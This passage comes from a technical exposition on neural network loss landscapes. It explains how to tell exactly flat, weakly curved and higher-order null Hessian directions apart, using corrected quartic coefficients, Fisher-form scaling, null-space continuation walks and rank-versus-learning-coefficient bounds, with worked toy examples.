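For the behavioural loss, the corrected coefficient has a more stable form. Moving a distance t along v and readjusting by t²z changes the outputs by t²(½f″ + ∇f · z), where f″ is the second derivative of the outputs along v. The coefficient is the minimum over z of the mean square of the bracketed expression. Finding it is a least-squares problem whose solution cancels as much of the second-order change in the outputs as possible with first-order changes. The result cannot be negative, and no step subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

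The data affect how fast the loss rises in the earlier network with two tanh units, f(x) = tanh(w₁x) + tanh(w₂x), when both weights start at 1 and move apart. With two examples, x = 1 and x = 2, the quartic coefficient of the loss along the straight line is 0.088. Readjusting the sum of the weights lowers it by 86%, to 0.012, so the loss still rises quartically. With the single example x = 1, readjustment removes the whole increase in loss, because two weights can always keep one output fixed.

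Computing the pseudoinverse again requires a threshold for deciding which eigenvalues count as zero. At s = 0.001, the exactly flat direction of the two-weight network needs a readjustment of about 11t² along (1, 1)/√2, where the curvature is only 0.004. A program that treats this eigenvalue as zero leaves out the readjustment and returns 1/4 instead of 0. The vector b can be used to detect this error, because at a true minimum it is perpendicular to every null direction. Here it has a component of −0.09 along the direction that the program wrongly treated as null.

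### Several null directions at once

The formula gives a coefficient for one null vector v, but a Hessian with two or more null directions has infinitely many unit null vectors. In the two-weight network with s = 0, every direction at the origin is null. The coefficient in the direction at angle φ to the a-axis is ¼ sin²(2φ), so the loss is flat only along the axes. An eigenvalue routine may return any perpendicular pair of directions. If it returns the two axes, both coefficients are 0, which suggests that the loss is flat in every direction. If it returns the two diagonals, both are 1/4, and the flat directions are missed.

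In general, the coefficient is a polynomial of degree four in the components of v within the null space. With 2 null directions this polynomial has 5 coefficients, and with 100 it has about 4.4 million. The exactly flat directions are the unit vectors where the polynomial is zero, and a numerical search for them can get stuck in local minima.

Adding a symmetry generator to v does not change v's coefficient, so one can project out the generators of the known symmetries and search only the remaining null directions. In a ReLU network, however, the known symmetries may account for only a small part of the null space.

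### Growth of the Fisher matrix

An alternative is to measure how strongly the outputs respond at each point of the line instead of how far the loss has risen. Suppose the outputs change in proportion to t^k along a unit vector u, so that the behavioural loss rises as t^(2k). The derivative of the outputs along u is then proportional to t^(k−1), and the Fisher quadratic form uᵀF(w* + tu)u, which is the average square of this derivative, scales as t^(2(k−1)). On a log-log plot against t, the slope of the quadratic form is 0 for a direction with positive curvature, 2 if the loss rises as the fourth power of t, and 4 if it rises as the sixth.

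Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, proves this rule for a broad class of smooth statistical models when the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The test avoids subtracting two nearly equal losses and measures a quantity much larger than their difference. At t = 0.01, t² is 10⁻⁴, while t⁴/4 is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

Shirodkar also derives a check that needs only one small distance. Multiplying the Fisher form by t² and dividing by the KL divergence gives about 2k², which is 2 for a curved direction (k = 1) and 8 for a quartic one (k = 2). The quartic value would be 12 if the Fisher matrix equaled the Hessian of the divergence at every point, but the two differ away from the minimum because the residuals are no longer zero there.

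Shirodkar tested the rule by placing the weights at chosen distances from a known singular point. In a linear network with 6 inputs, 8 hidden units and 4 outputs, the predicted slope was 2 and the measured slope was 1.96 ± 0.07 over five random seeds. The corresponding contribution to the learning coefficient, 1/(2k), was 0.253, compared with a predicted 0.25. Measurements on mixtures of two and three Gaussians were within a few percent of the prediction.

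The rule inherits the curved-valley error. As Shirodkar notes, the tangent to a curved flat set leaves the set and picks up a finite exponent of its own. The two-weight network shows how serious this is:

| Setting and direction | Rise in loss along the line | Fisher form along the line | Corrected quartic coefficient | True type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1, (1, −1) | t⁴/4 | t² | 0 | exactly flat |
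| s = 0, (1, 1) | t⁴/4 | t² | 1/4 | higher-order |
| s = 0, (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | exactly flat |
| s = 0.001, (1, 1) | 2st² + √(2s)·t³ + t⁴/4 | (√(2s) + t)² | does not apply | weakly curved |

The exactly flat direction at s = 1 and the higher-order one at s = 0 give results of the same size and slope in both line tests, and only the readjustment distinguishes them. For the weakly curved direction, the Fisher form is constant at small t and grows as t² once t is well above 0.045, so this test also gives misleading results when the steps are long.

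The smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix can help detect a curved valley. Shirodkar proves that this eigenvalue shrinks at the same rate as the Fisher form, but only if the leading change in the log-probabilities is not a combination of the first-order changes the other weights can produce. For a quartic direction, this is the condition for the corrected coefficient to be positive. In the two-weight network at s = 1, the condition fails, and the smallest eigenvalue stays at zero while the Fisher form grows as t². For the two tanh units on the examples x = 1 and x = 2, both the eigenvalue and the Fisher form grow as t². In a larger network, other exact symmetries also keep the smallest eigenvalue at zero, so one would have to remove their generators first.

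A mixture of two Gaussians violates the same condition less obviously. Moving the two means apart by a small distance δ widens the distribution in proportion to δ², and the Fisher form along this direction grows as δ². If the model also has an adjustable variance, lowering it cancels the widening, and the divergence then rises only as δ⁶, or as δ⁸ when the two components have equal weight. Shirodkar found that with all the parameters free and unequal weights, the two smallest Fisher eigenvalues shrank as δ⁴ and δ⁸, and none shrank as δ². The successful mixture tests held the variance fixed.

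The exponents of single directions also do not always add up to the learning coefficient. Shirodkar gives the example of the divergence ½(u²a² + u⁶). At the origin, it rises as the sixth power along u, which suggests a contribution of 1/6, but the learning coefficient there is 1/2, with multiplicity 2. At every other point of the line u = 0, the divergence rises quadratically in u.

The rule also works poorly when training, rather than the experimenter, moves the weights. In linear networks approaching a low-rank solution, the fitted slopes did not fall on the predicted even numbers, and a spurious group appeared near 1.4. One cause is that such measurements often use training-loss gradients, which shrink as the residuals do. With squared error, this can produce a straight line with the wrong slope, so a good fit does not guarantee a correct exponent.

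### Measurements in trained networks

Published plots of the loss along Hessian eigenvectors mostly show the steepest directions. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) plots the loss along the eigenvectors of the four largest eigenvalues, for networks with 13 weights trained to separate two classes. Those eigenvectors are the right choice for the paper's purpose, which was to compare sharp minima with flat ones, but the plots don't show how the loss changes along the null directions.

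Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, plot the loss along the directions of greatest positive and greatest negative curvature in image classifiers with up to about 7 million weights. They also fit parabolas to the loss along random lines, but only to estimate the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Random lines don't test null directions well, because they almost always have some component in the curved directions. In the earlier linear network, which has 460 weights and 60 curved directions, the curved component makes up 13% of a random direction's squared length on average. The slope at small t along a random line would therefore be 2, even though 400 eigenvalues are zero.

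The closest thing to an exponent test on trained networks measures the Fisher form. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) selects a direction that a trained network seems to have stopped using and computes the Fisher form at 16 distances t between 0.01 and 0.5. Errors in the direction dominate at small t, so the program tries different lower ends for the fitting range and keeps the range with the best straight-line fit. The calculation needs at least single precision because the signal is lost in coarser formats.

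The main targets are hidden units whose incoming and outgoing weights have all shrunk to zero. Increasing both sets of weights in proportion to t makes the unit's output grow as t² for ReLU and GELU (k = 2) and as t³ for squared ReLU (k = 3). The two-weight network at s = 0 is the linear version of such a unit. Its loss is flat along each axis and quartic along the diagonals.

The measured values matched these predictions closely. In small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, Shirodkar obtained k = 2.99 for squared ReLU and 1.99 for GELU. Vision transformers trained from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes gave 3.00 for squared ReLU and 2.02 to 2.03 for GELU. In one GELU network, however, the unused direction mixed many units, so a scan along a single unit gave a meaningless 1.3. In another transformer, trained with the Muon optimiser, no direction gave a clean power law.

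These results are good evidence that training can produce higher-order directions as well as exactly flat and weakly curved ones. They do not show how common higher-order directions are among the directions with near-zero Hessian eigenvalues in a typical network, because the method starts from a suspected structure instead of the Hessian's null space. The scans also hold all other weights fixed, so readjusting those weights might cancel the rise in loss.

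Curved symmetries caused this ambiguity in DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer that Shirodkar examined after fine-tuning. Rotating the query and key matrices of an attention head together leaves the network's function unchanged, but the Fisher form along the tangent grew with slope 2, as it would for a quartic direction. Shirodkar classified the direction as a symmetry because its Fisher form was about a million times smaller than that of an ordinary direction. That gap is convincing for this network, but size is not a reliable criterion in general, since the flat and quartic directions of the two-weight network have the same Fisher form, t².

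None of these papers fits the growth of the loss along null eigenvectors of a trained network's Hessian or computes the corrected quartic coefficient there.

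## Following a flat direction away from the trained network

A straight-line probe moves off the floor of a curved valley, and the corrected quartic coefficient accounts only for the valley's first bend. A walk can follow later bends because it takes a short step along a null direction, readjusts all the weights to lower the loss, finds the null directions at the new point and repeats. An exactly flat direction continues as a curve of weights that all compute the same function, so the walk can follow it a long way. A higher-order or weakly curved direction has no such curve, so either the loss rises with distance or the corrections bring the weights back to the start.

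### The steps of a walk

Huang and colleagues call their version Hessian Null Space Continuation. It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of inputs, the *probe set*. The function-matching loss is half the behavioural loss on these inputs, so the trained network is an exact minimum.
2. Find the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.
3. Keep those whose eigenvalue is below a chosen fraction of the largest one. The fraction ranges from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ between experiments.
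4. Take a *flat step* in the space that these eigenvectors span, either at random or towards a goal such as a different internal representation.
5. Take several *restoring steps* of gradient descent on the function-matching loss.
6. If the loss is still above a limit, undo the move, shorten the flat step and recompute the null space.

The second step uses LOBPCG, an iterative method that starts from a block of perpendicular vectors and lowers the curvature along all of them together. Like Lanczos, it needs only matrix-vector products. For an image classifier with 22 million weights, a block of 64 vectors takes up 5.6 gigabytes. The program uses the Gauss–Newton matrix G in place of the Hessian.

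When a walk has a goal, the program takes the gradient of the goal and divides its component along each eigenvector by 1 + h/h₀, where h is the eigenvalue and h₀ is the threshold. It does this without using explicit eigenvectors. The division halves the component along a direction at the threshold, so this soft cutoff also lets through some movement along directions above the threshold.

The choice of loss matters because training leaves a small gradient in the task loss, which can raise that loss even along a direction without curvature. Huang and colleagues tested this by taking 300 steps in the least favourable flat direction. The task loss ended at about ten times its original value in walks that restored the task loss, but stayed within 10% of that value in walks that restored the function-matching loss.

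### One step along the hyperbola

For the two-weight network at a = b = 1, the function-matching loss is ½(ab − 1)². Its Hessian at that point has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the null direction is (1, −1)/√2. A step of length 0.1 in this direction leads to (1.0707, 0.9293), where the product ab is 0.995 and the loss is 1.25 × 10⁻⁵.

With a step size of 0.25, each restoring step roughly halves the gap between ab and 1. After twelve steps the loss is about 6 × 10⁻¹³ and the weights are near (1.073, 0.932), back on the curve ab = 1 and still almost exactly 0.1 from the start.

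The null direction has turned to (0.755, −0.656). Another step of 0.1 in this direction lowers the product by 0.005, as before, while a step in the old direction would lower it by 0.015. Huang and colleagues likewise found that recomputing the null space more often always lowered the final loss in their networks, and that it was essential with large steps.

A walk can also fail on an exactly flat curve. The curvature across the valley is a² + b², which grows as the weights become unequal. With a step size of 0.25, the restoring steps become unstable once a² + b² exceeds 8, at a ≈ 2.8, even though the curve ab = 1 continues without end. So one should retry with smaller restoring steps before concluding that a flat curve has ended.

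### When restoring barely moves the weights

The same settings give a very different result for x² + y⁴. A flat step to y = 0.1 raises the loss to 10⁻⁴. Each restoring step then multiplies y by 1 − y², which at first reduces it by only 1%. Twelve steps bring y down to 0.09 and the loss to 6.5 × 10⁻⁵.

If the walk keeps repeating this cycle in the y-direction, y settles near 0.16, where twelve restoring steps undo one flat step. The loss there is about 6 × 10⁻⁴. The program would accept every step under a limit of 10⁻², and hundreds of accepted steps would look like a long flat valley, although the only minimum is the origin.

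Recomputing the null space at y = 0.16 shows the mistake in this example, because the curvature along y is about 0.3, too large to count as flat next to the curvature of 2 along x. The rise is easier to miss in a large network. A step of length 1 spread evenly over 4,000 separate quartic directions raises the loss by only 0.00025 and gives each direction a curvature of 0.003.

Restoring also does little along weakly curved directions. Gradient descent becomes unstable if its step size exceeds 2/h_max, so each step shrinks a displacement along a direction with curvature h_max/1000 by at most 0.2%, and twelve steps shrink it by at most 2.4%. Restoring therefore corrects errors in the steep directions, and only the loss limit stops drift along the weakly curved ones.

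Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, show when restoring is fast. They call a minimum Morse–Bott if the minima around it form a smooth surface whose tangent directions include every null direction, so every null direction is exactly flat. They prove that, for any loss with continuous second derivatives, this property is equivalent to the excess loss being at most a constant times the squared gradient norm. Under that bound, gradient descent with a suitable step size reduces the excess loss by at least a fixed factor per step. A single higher-order direction breaks both the Morse–Bott property and the bound. A very small positive curvature preserves both but makes the guaranteed factor close to 1.

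Where flat curves cross, a successful walk may be poor evidence of the direction of its first step. Suppose that at s = 0 a flat step takes the two-weight network from the origin to (0.1, 0.05), in a higher-order direction. After a few thousand restoring steps, the weights are near (0.087, 0), on the flat a-axis.

### Walks from recurrent networks

Huang and colleagues' main small-scale test used recurrent networks with 64 tanh units. These networks process a sequence one step at a time, and they had to remember the last nonzero value on each of three input channels. Training stopped at a loss of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but the walks could raise the task loss to 10⁻², which is 200 times higher.

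The walks without a goal used a threshold of 10⁻³ and took 600 flat steps, each followed by twelve restoring steps. The networks they reached still solved the task with over 99.9% accuracy, but they stored the memories differently. The original network stored each of the eight combinations of memories at its own fixed point, a hidden state that stays the same without input. At the end of one walk, the fixed points had disappeared, and the hidden state kept drifting within one of eight separate regions.

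The number of directions available to a walk depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 4,611 eigenvalues, 1,701 (37%) are below 10⁻⁷ times the largest, and 4,418 (96%) are below 10⁻³ times the largest. A step of length 1 along the steepest permitted direction raises the function-matching loss by about 0.005 at the looser threshold and about 5 × 10⁻⁷ at the tighter one.

Known symmetries account for few of these directions. Each hidden unit in this architecture has two biases that enter only as a sum, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing, which gives 64 exactly flat directions. Tanh units have no rescaling symmetry that would add more. These bias shifts also leave the hidden states unchanged, so they cannot explain the new memory mechanisms.

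The ablation experiments suggest that the walks relied on weakly curved directions. In walks towards a different representation, a threshold of 10⁻⁷ kept the task loss near its original value, while looser thresholds changed the representation faster but led to a higher loss. At 10⁻⁹, neither the loss nor the representation changed. If exactly flat directions had been able to change the representation, the walk should still have moved along them. But an inaccurate solution of the linear system behind the soft cutoff could also have stopped the walk, so this evidence is not conclusive.

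Restoring also reversed only part of the increase in task loss. With flat steps of length 0.3, walks without restoring ended at 6.6 times the original task loss, and walks with twelve restoring steps ended at 3.6 times. Huang and colleagues describe restoring as a safeguard that limits drift rather than a projection that removes it.

### Walks from a vision transformer

The larger test started from a vision transformer with 22 million weights, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The probe set held 512 images from another dataset, Places-365. The walk was steered towards internal representations unlike the original ones. It used a threshold of 10⁻⁷ and a loss limit of 10⁻².

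The weights changed by only 1.3% of their norm, but the new representations were less similar to the original ones than an untrained network's were, according to the similarity measure used for steering. The network's top prediction for each probe image stayed the same throughout, and ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Random noise that reduced accuracy by the same amount left the representations almost unchanged, with a similarity above 0.98 out of 1.

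The probe set is too small to show that the function stayed the same on all images. With 1,000 outputs for each of 512 images, G has rank at most 512,000, so at least 21 million directions are null on the probe set, whatever the structure of the network. The walk may have followed directions that are flat on those 512 images but not on others.

The agreement is approximate. On fresh images, the altered networks sometimes chose a different class from the original, most often on drawings and other unusual renderings. They still agreed with the original about as well as networks did when Huang and colleagues repeated the final stage of training with a new random seed. In a related set of walks, using a larger probe set better preserved accuracy on unseen images.

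### Controls that separate the three cases

A long walk at low loss shows that weights far from the trained network give nearly the same outputs as it does on the probe set. Calling the path exactly flat requires three further checks.

The most direct check is to tighten the tolerance. If the loss limit is τ, the three kinds of direction allow different distances:

| Direction | Farthest distance under the limit | Distance left after complete restoring |
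|---|---|---|
| Exactly flat | does not depend on τ | nearly all |
| Quartic, y⁴ | τ^(1/4) | 0 |
| Weakly curved, ηy² | (τ/η)^(1/2) | 0 |

Lowering τ from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰ shortens the quartic distance from 0.32 to 0.0032. With η = 0.01, the weakly curved distance falls from 1 to 0.0001. On the hyperbola, a walk with suitably small steps reaches the same point for both values of τ. The eigenvalue threshold also needs tightening, since a loose one counts weakly curved directions as flat at every step.

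Another check is to evaluate the function-matching loss on fresh inputs. A path can have zero loss on the probe set because the set has too few examples, as in the side-by-side pair of networks with a single example. If the loss is negligible on the probe set but not on new inputs, one can enlarge the probe set and repeat the walk. The choice of new inputs matters. In the recurrent networks, the endpoint of the walk without a goal matched the original on ordinary inputs but failed on input pulses stronger than those in training, which the original still handled.

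The last check is to stop taking flat steps and keep restoring until the loss reaches the rounding floor, recording how far the weights are from the start. For outputs of size 1, the floor is about 10⁻¹⁴ in single precision. On the hyperbola, the loss reaches the floor about 15 restoring steps after the flat step, and the weights are still 0.1 from the start. For x² + y⁴, reaching the floor with the same step size takes about five million steps, by which time y has fallen to 0.0003.

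Longer steps make this check practical. *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang, 2024) uses the Polyak step, whose size is the loss above its minimum divided by the squared gradient norm. On y⁴, each step multiplies y by ¾, so twelve steps take y from 0.1 to 0.003. The Polyak step requires the minimum loss, which is known here because the function-matching loss is zero at the start. In a valley with steep sides, a long step can move the weights off the valley floor, so the method alternates runs of short steps with single long ones.

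The mixed method was tested on a matrix factorisation with four columns where two would have been enough. The extra columns make the loss rise quartically away from its minima. Ordinary gradient descent slowed down progressively, while the mixed method kept converging quickly. In a walk away from the trained network, restoring the weights this way would bring a displacement along a quartic direction back to the start but leave one along an exactly flat direction in place.

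The loss and gradient can also show that restoring is incomplete. In *A short proof of near-linear convergence of adaptive gradient descent* (2026), Davis and Drusvyatskiy divide the excess loss by the gradient's length to the power 4/3. This ratio tends to zero at a quadratic minimum but stays at about 0.16 for y⁴. A weakly curved direction can also keep the ratio high for a long time, so a high value doesn't identify the cause. Their proof assumes a convex loss with an isolated minimum, but continuous symmetries rule out isolated minima.

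### Paths between separately trained networks

Many researchers have found paths of low loss between networks trained from different random starting weights. These paths show that a region of low loss is connected, which is a weaker property than exact flatness. In the two-weight network with s = 0.001, for example, a path through the origin joins the two separate branches of minima, and the squared error along it never exceeds one millionth.

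With a positive tolerance, a walk can also move around a regular minimum. Tahir and Katz (2020), in *Numerical Exploration of Training Loss Level-Sets in Deep Neural Networks*, alternate steps perpendicular to the gradient with corrections that return the loss to a small positive value. Around the regular minimum of x² + ηy², this procedure could circle forever on an ellipse of constant loss.

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Loss Space in Neural Networks is Continuous and Fully Connected*, build paths by repeatedly moving one network's weights slightly towards another's and retraining briefly. They observe that the region below their loss threshold has as many dimensions as the whole weight space. This is true around any minimum of a continuous loss, however sharp, if the threshold is above the loss at that minimum. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applies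 the method to networks that learned addition modulo 97 and keeps the loss below 0.0015 along the path. This limit also allows the loss to vary below it.

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, connected image classifiers by such paths and found that the loss was often lower inside the path than at its ends, while the curvature rose sharply. The loss is therefore not constant along these paths.

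Some connecting paths leave the training outputs exactly unchanged. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that earlier work used continuous symmetries to derive connecting curves along which the function stays the same for every input. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) constructs other paths for networks with more hidden units than training examples, provided the activations on those examples are linearly independent. The output weights first shift onto a subset of units large enough to reproduce every training output. The incoming weights of the remaining units can then change freely without affecting the training outputs, though outputs on new data may change.

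## Comparing the Hessian rank with the learning coefficient

A walk tests one path at a time, but a large network can have thousands of null directions. Comparing the rank r of the Hessian with the learning coefficient λ at the minimum tests them all together. Each curved direction contributes 1/2 to λ and exactly flat ones contribute nothing, so any excess of λ over r/2 must come from null directions along which the loss rises.

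This excess is limited. For a network with d weights and an analytic loss (one that equals its own Taylor series near every point), any minimum satisfies

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

### Proof of the bounds

Put the minimum at the origin and shift the loss so that its value there is zero. Let the coordinates u cover the r curved directions and the coordinates v cover the d − r null directions. The proof first separates the two groups:

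1. For each small v, adjust u until the loss is as low as possible. The positive curvature in u guarantees a single lowest point nearby. Call the loss at that point g(v).
2. Measure u from this lowest point. The loss becomes g(v) plus a quadratic form in u whose coefficients vary smoothly with the weights.
3. Rescale u to absorb the coefficients. What remains is L = |u|² + g(v).

This result is the *splitting lemma*. The remainder g is the loss left after the other weights readjust, so its fourth-order term along a null direction has the corrected quartic coefficient from the line probe.

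The change of coordinates does not affect λ, because it stretches small volumes only by factors between two positive constants. Moreover, λ is the sum of the values for the two parts. The integral of e^(−nL) over the weights shrinks as n^(−λ), up to logarithms, and here it is an integral over u times an integral over v, so the exponents add. Writing λ_g for the learning coefficient of g, we get

λ = r/2 + λ_g.

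The lower bound follows because λ_g is never negative. For the upper bound, g has no constant, linear or quadratic terms, and its lowest power cannot be odd. Near the origin, g is therefore at most C|v|⁴ for some constant C, so every v within a distance (ε/C)^(1/4) of the origin has g below ε. These points fill a volume proportional to ε^((d−r)/4), so λ_g is at most (d − r)/4.

The lower bound is the older of the two. Bushnaq (2024) describes it as a known result in *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, and a reader outlines a proof using the splitting lemma in a comment on that post. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) give the full proof for analytic losses in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*.

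Bushnaq first proved the upper bound with a 3 in place of the 4, and Dmitry Vaintrob then spotted the improvement. An earlier version covers sums of squares, which include squared error on noiseless targets. Graziani (2026) quotes it in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* from Lin's *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010).

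Known symmetries tighten the upper bound. The remainder g does not change along an exact symmetry, so only the null directions that the counting test leaves unexplained can add to λ. If there are q of them, λ is at most r/2 + q/4. Graziani proves this for networks with polynomial activations. In the two-weight network with s > 0, the rescaling symmetry explains the only null direction, so q = 0 and λ is exactly 1/2.

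### Reading the difference

For an analytic loss, λ = r/2 exactly when g vanishes in a neighbourhood of the minimum. In that case the minimum is Morse–Bott, so every null direction is exactly flat.

A positive difference means the loss rises along at least one null direction, even after the other weights readjust. This happens when the loss has only higher-order terms in a direction, like y in x² + y⁴. It also happens where flat sets cross, because the loss rises in the directions between them.

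| Loss and minimum | Hessian eigenvalues | r | λ | m | λ − r/2 | Largest possible λ − r/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ab − s)², s = 1, balanced | 4, 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| (ab − s)², s = 0.001, balanced | 0.004, 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| (ab − s)², s = 0, origin | 0, 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x² + y⁴, origin | 2, 0 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x⁴ + y⁴, origin | 0, 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

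λ is the same in all three rows for the two-weight network, so the test depends on counting the rank correctly. At s = 0.001, a threshold above 0.004 counts the eigenvalue 4s as zero and gives a rank of 0. The difference then appears to be 1/2, as at the crossing, and the regular direction (1, 1) looks singular.

Every curved direction that falls below the threshold adds 1/2 to the apparent difference, while a quartic direction adds at most 1/4. The upper bound on λ can therefore sometimes reveal that curved directions were missed. In the nearly linear teacher network, with 460 weights and λ = 220, one might count only the 60 large eigenvalues. With a rank of 60, λ could be at most 30 + 400/4 = 130, so the count must be too low. If the remaining directions are exactly flat, this check works only when more than half of the supposed null directions are really curved. In the two-weight network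 at s = 0.001, exactly half of them are curved, so the check does not detect the wrong rank.

Counting too many eigenvalues produces the opposite contradiction. If rounding lifts the zero eigenvalue of the two-weight network above the threshold, the computed rank is 2 and r/2 = 1, which exceeds λ. If λ is clearly below r/2, the computed rank is too high, the estimate of λ is too low, or the loss does not meet the theorem's conditions.

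### Different minima with the same numbers

The losses x⁴ + y⁴ and x²y² both have λ = 1/2 and a Hessian of rank 0, yet the minimum of x⁴ + y⁴ is isolated, while x²y² is zero along both axes. The multiplicity separates them in principle, since it is 1 for x⁴ + y⁴ and 2 for x²y², but it changes the area of the low-loss region only by a logarithmic factor. Within the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1, the area with loss below ε is about 6 times larger for x²y² than for x⁴ + y⁴ at ε = 10⁻⁴, and about 11 times larger at ε = 10⁻⁸.

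Some pairs of losses have the same multiplicity too. Hoogland and colleagues list w₁²w₂⁴ and (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, which both have λ = 1/4, m = 1 and a zero Hessian at the origin. The minima of w₁²w₂⁴ again fill both axes, but the other loss has an isolated minimum at the origin and rises as the eighth power of the distance from it. One has to probe or follow particular directions to tell these two apart.

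The difference λ − r/2 gives only a lower bound on the number of higher-order directions. Each null direction can add at most 1/4, so if the difference is 5, g depends on at least 20 of the null coordinates. The exact number can't be determined from the difference alone, because a value of 1/2 can come from two quartic directions, three sixth-order ones or a crossing.

### Linear networks

We can apply the test without sampling when λ is known exactly. Deep linear networks are the best-understood case. Singh and colleagues give formulas for the Hessian rank, and Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, credits Aoyagi with exact values of λ.

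Muta and Imaizumi compare the two numbers in a linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs. The target map has rank 1, so one hidden unit is enough and the other is unused. The 26 weights can switch off the unused unit in three ways:

| Weights of the unused unit | r | λ | λ − r/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming zero, outgoing nonzero | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Incoming nonzero, outgoing zero | 21 | 21/2 | 0 |
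| All zero | 12 | 7 | 1 |

When all its weights are zero, the unused unit behaves like the two-weight network at s = 0. The other hidden unit can compensate for some changes to these weights, so only 2 incoming weights p and 9 outgoing weights q matter. The remainder is g = |p|²|q|², which is zero if either group is zero. Its learning coefficient is half the number of weights in the smaller group, so it is 1 here. As in the two-weight network, λ can stay the same while the rank drops. Here λ is 7 both at the crossing, where both groups are zero, and at the neighbouring minima where only the incoming weights are zero.

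Muta and Imaizumi also study a linear network with three layers of weights, 5 inputs, hidden layers of 3 and 2 units, and one output. They set one layer to zero at a time, so that the network outputs zero. The Hessian rank is 2, 3 or 5 when the last, middle or first layer is zero, respectively, and λ is half the rank. (The text gives λ = 1/2 when the last layer is zero, but the paper's formula gives 1, and 1/2 would violate the lower bound.) All the null directions at these three minima are exactly flat.

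Setting several layers to zero at once creates crossings. For a chain of k single weights with loss (w₁w₂⋯w_k)², the origin has rank 0, λ = 1/2 and multiplicity k. The upper bound on λ is k/4, so it becomes looser as k grows.

### Networks with polynomial activations

Several results from 2026 give exact values beyond linear networks. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, study networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. With N inputs, K hidden units and C outputs, they obtain

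λ = K(N + C − 1)/2,

until this reaches a ceiling of CN(N + 1)/4. The network has K(N + C) weights, and each hidden unit has one rescaling symmetry. Below the ceiling, λ is therefore half the number of weights that remain after removing the symmetries, and the difference λ − r/2 is zero. Above the ceiling, more hidden units add only exactly flat directions. The formula holds for generic weights and for layer sizes at which no unexpected dependence between the units occurs. Cullen and colleagues warn that it does not classify every solution.

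Graziani proves a similar result for networks whose activation raises its input to a fixed power. The result depends on the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's function with respect to its weights. If this rank is as large as the symmetries allow at every real setting of the weights that gives the function, then λ is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the symmetries, and m = 1. If the rank is lower at one of these settings, λ is smaller.

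For networks with one hidden layer and a power of at least 3, the rank drops only when a unit is inactive or duplicates another, provided no layer is wider than the one before it. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) extends this to deep networks and any layer widths, but only for very high powers. With a maximum width of 3, its theorem requires a power above 54 for two layers of weights and above 324 for three.

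The smallest network of this kind has output ba^k·x^k. Graziani finds that λ is 1/2 for any nonzero target and 1/(2k) for a target of zero. For k = 2 and a zero target, the loss is proportional to b²a⁴. At a = 0, b = 1, both directions are null, so the Hessian has rank 0. The loss is exactly flat along b but quartic along a, which makes λ 1/4, and the test correctly reports a higher-order direction.

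For losses that are polynomials in two weights, the algorithm by Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues always gives λ exactly, so the comparison then requires only the rank of the 2 × 2 Hessian. They applied the algorithm to polynomial networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer and found that λ can fall as layers are added.

Exact values are rarer for smooth activations that are not polynomials. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* gives a formula for Hessians whose rank lies strictly between 0 and d, but the formula does not apply where sets of minima cross. Kurumadani derives upper bounds at these crossings for networks with one hidden layer.

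The rule is simplest for one input and one output, with every weight of the redundant units at zero. One adds up the powers that appear in the activation's Taylor series, from the smallest up and using each once, until the sum reaches the number of incoming weights of the redundant units. If the last power would exceed that number, only the fraction of it that fits is counted. The number of powers used, including any fraction and capped at the number of outgoing weights, is the largest amount that the redundant units can add to 2λ.

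For tanh the items have sizes 1, 3, 5, .... Two redundant units give a capacity of 2, which holds the item of size 1 and a third of the item of size 3. The total is 4/3 items, so λ is at most 2/3 if the network has no other units, compared with the general upper bound of 1 for four weights and rank 0. Kurumadani reports that the rule matches the known exact values for networks with one input. In that case λ − r/2 is 2/3, which is not a multiple of 1/4, so no number of separate quartic directions could produce it.

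### ReLU networks

The proof assumes an analytic loss, and the kink in a ReLU can invalidate the upper bound. An example is the sum of two ReLU units with adjustable biases, f(x) = σ(x − b₁) + σ(x − b₂), where x is standard normal and both trained biases are zero. Raising b₁ by t and lowering b₂ by t changes the output by t − |x| when |x| is below t, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The change is about t in size and affects a fraction of inputs proportional to t, so the average squared change is about 0.27|t|³.

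This loss rises as the third power of distance on both sides of the minimum, which a smooth loss cannot do. The direction is null and contributes 1/3 to λ. The loss has positive curvature when both biases move together, so the rank is 1 and λ is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, above the theorem's maximum of 3/4. For the two tanh units from the counting test, whose weights also moved apart, the loss rose as the fourth power instead.

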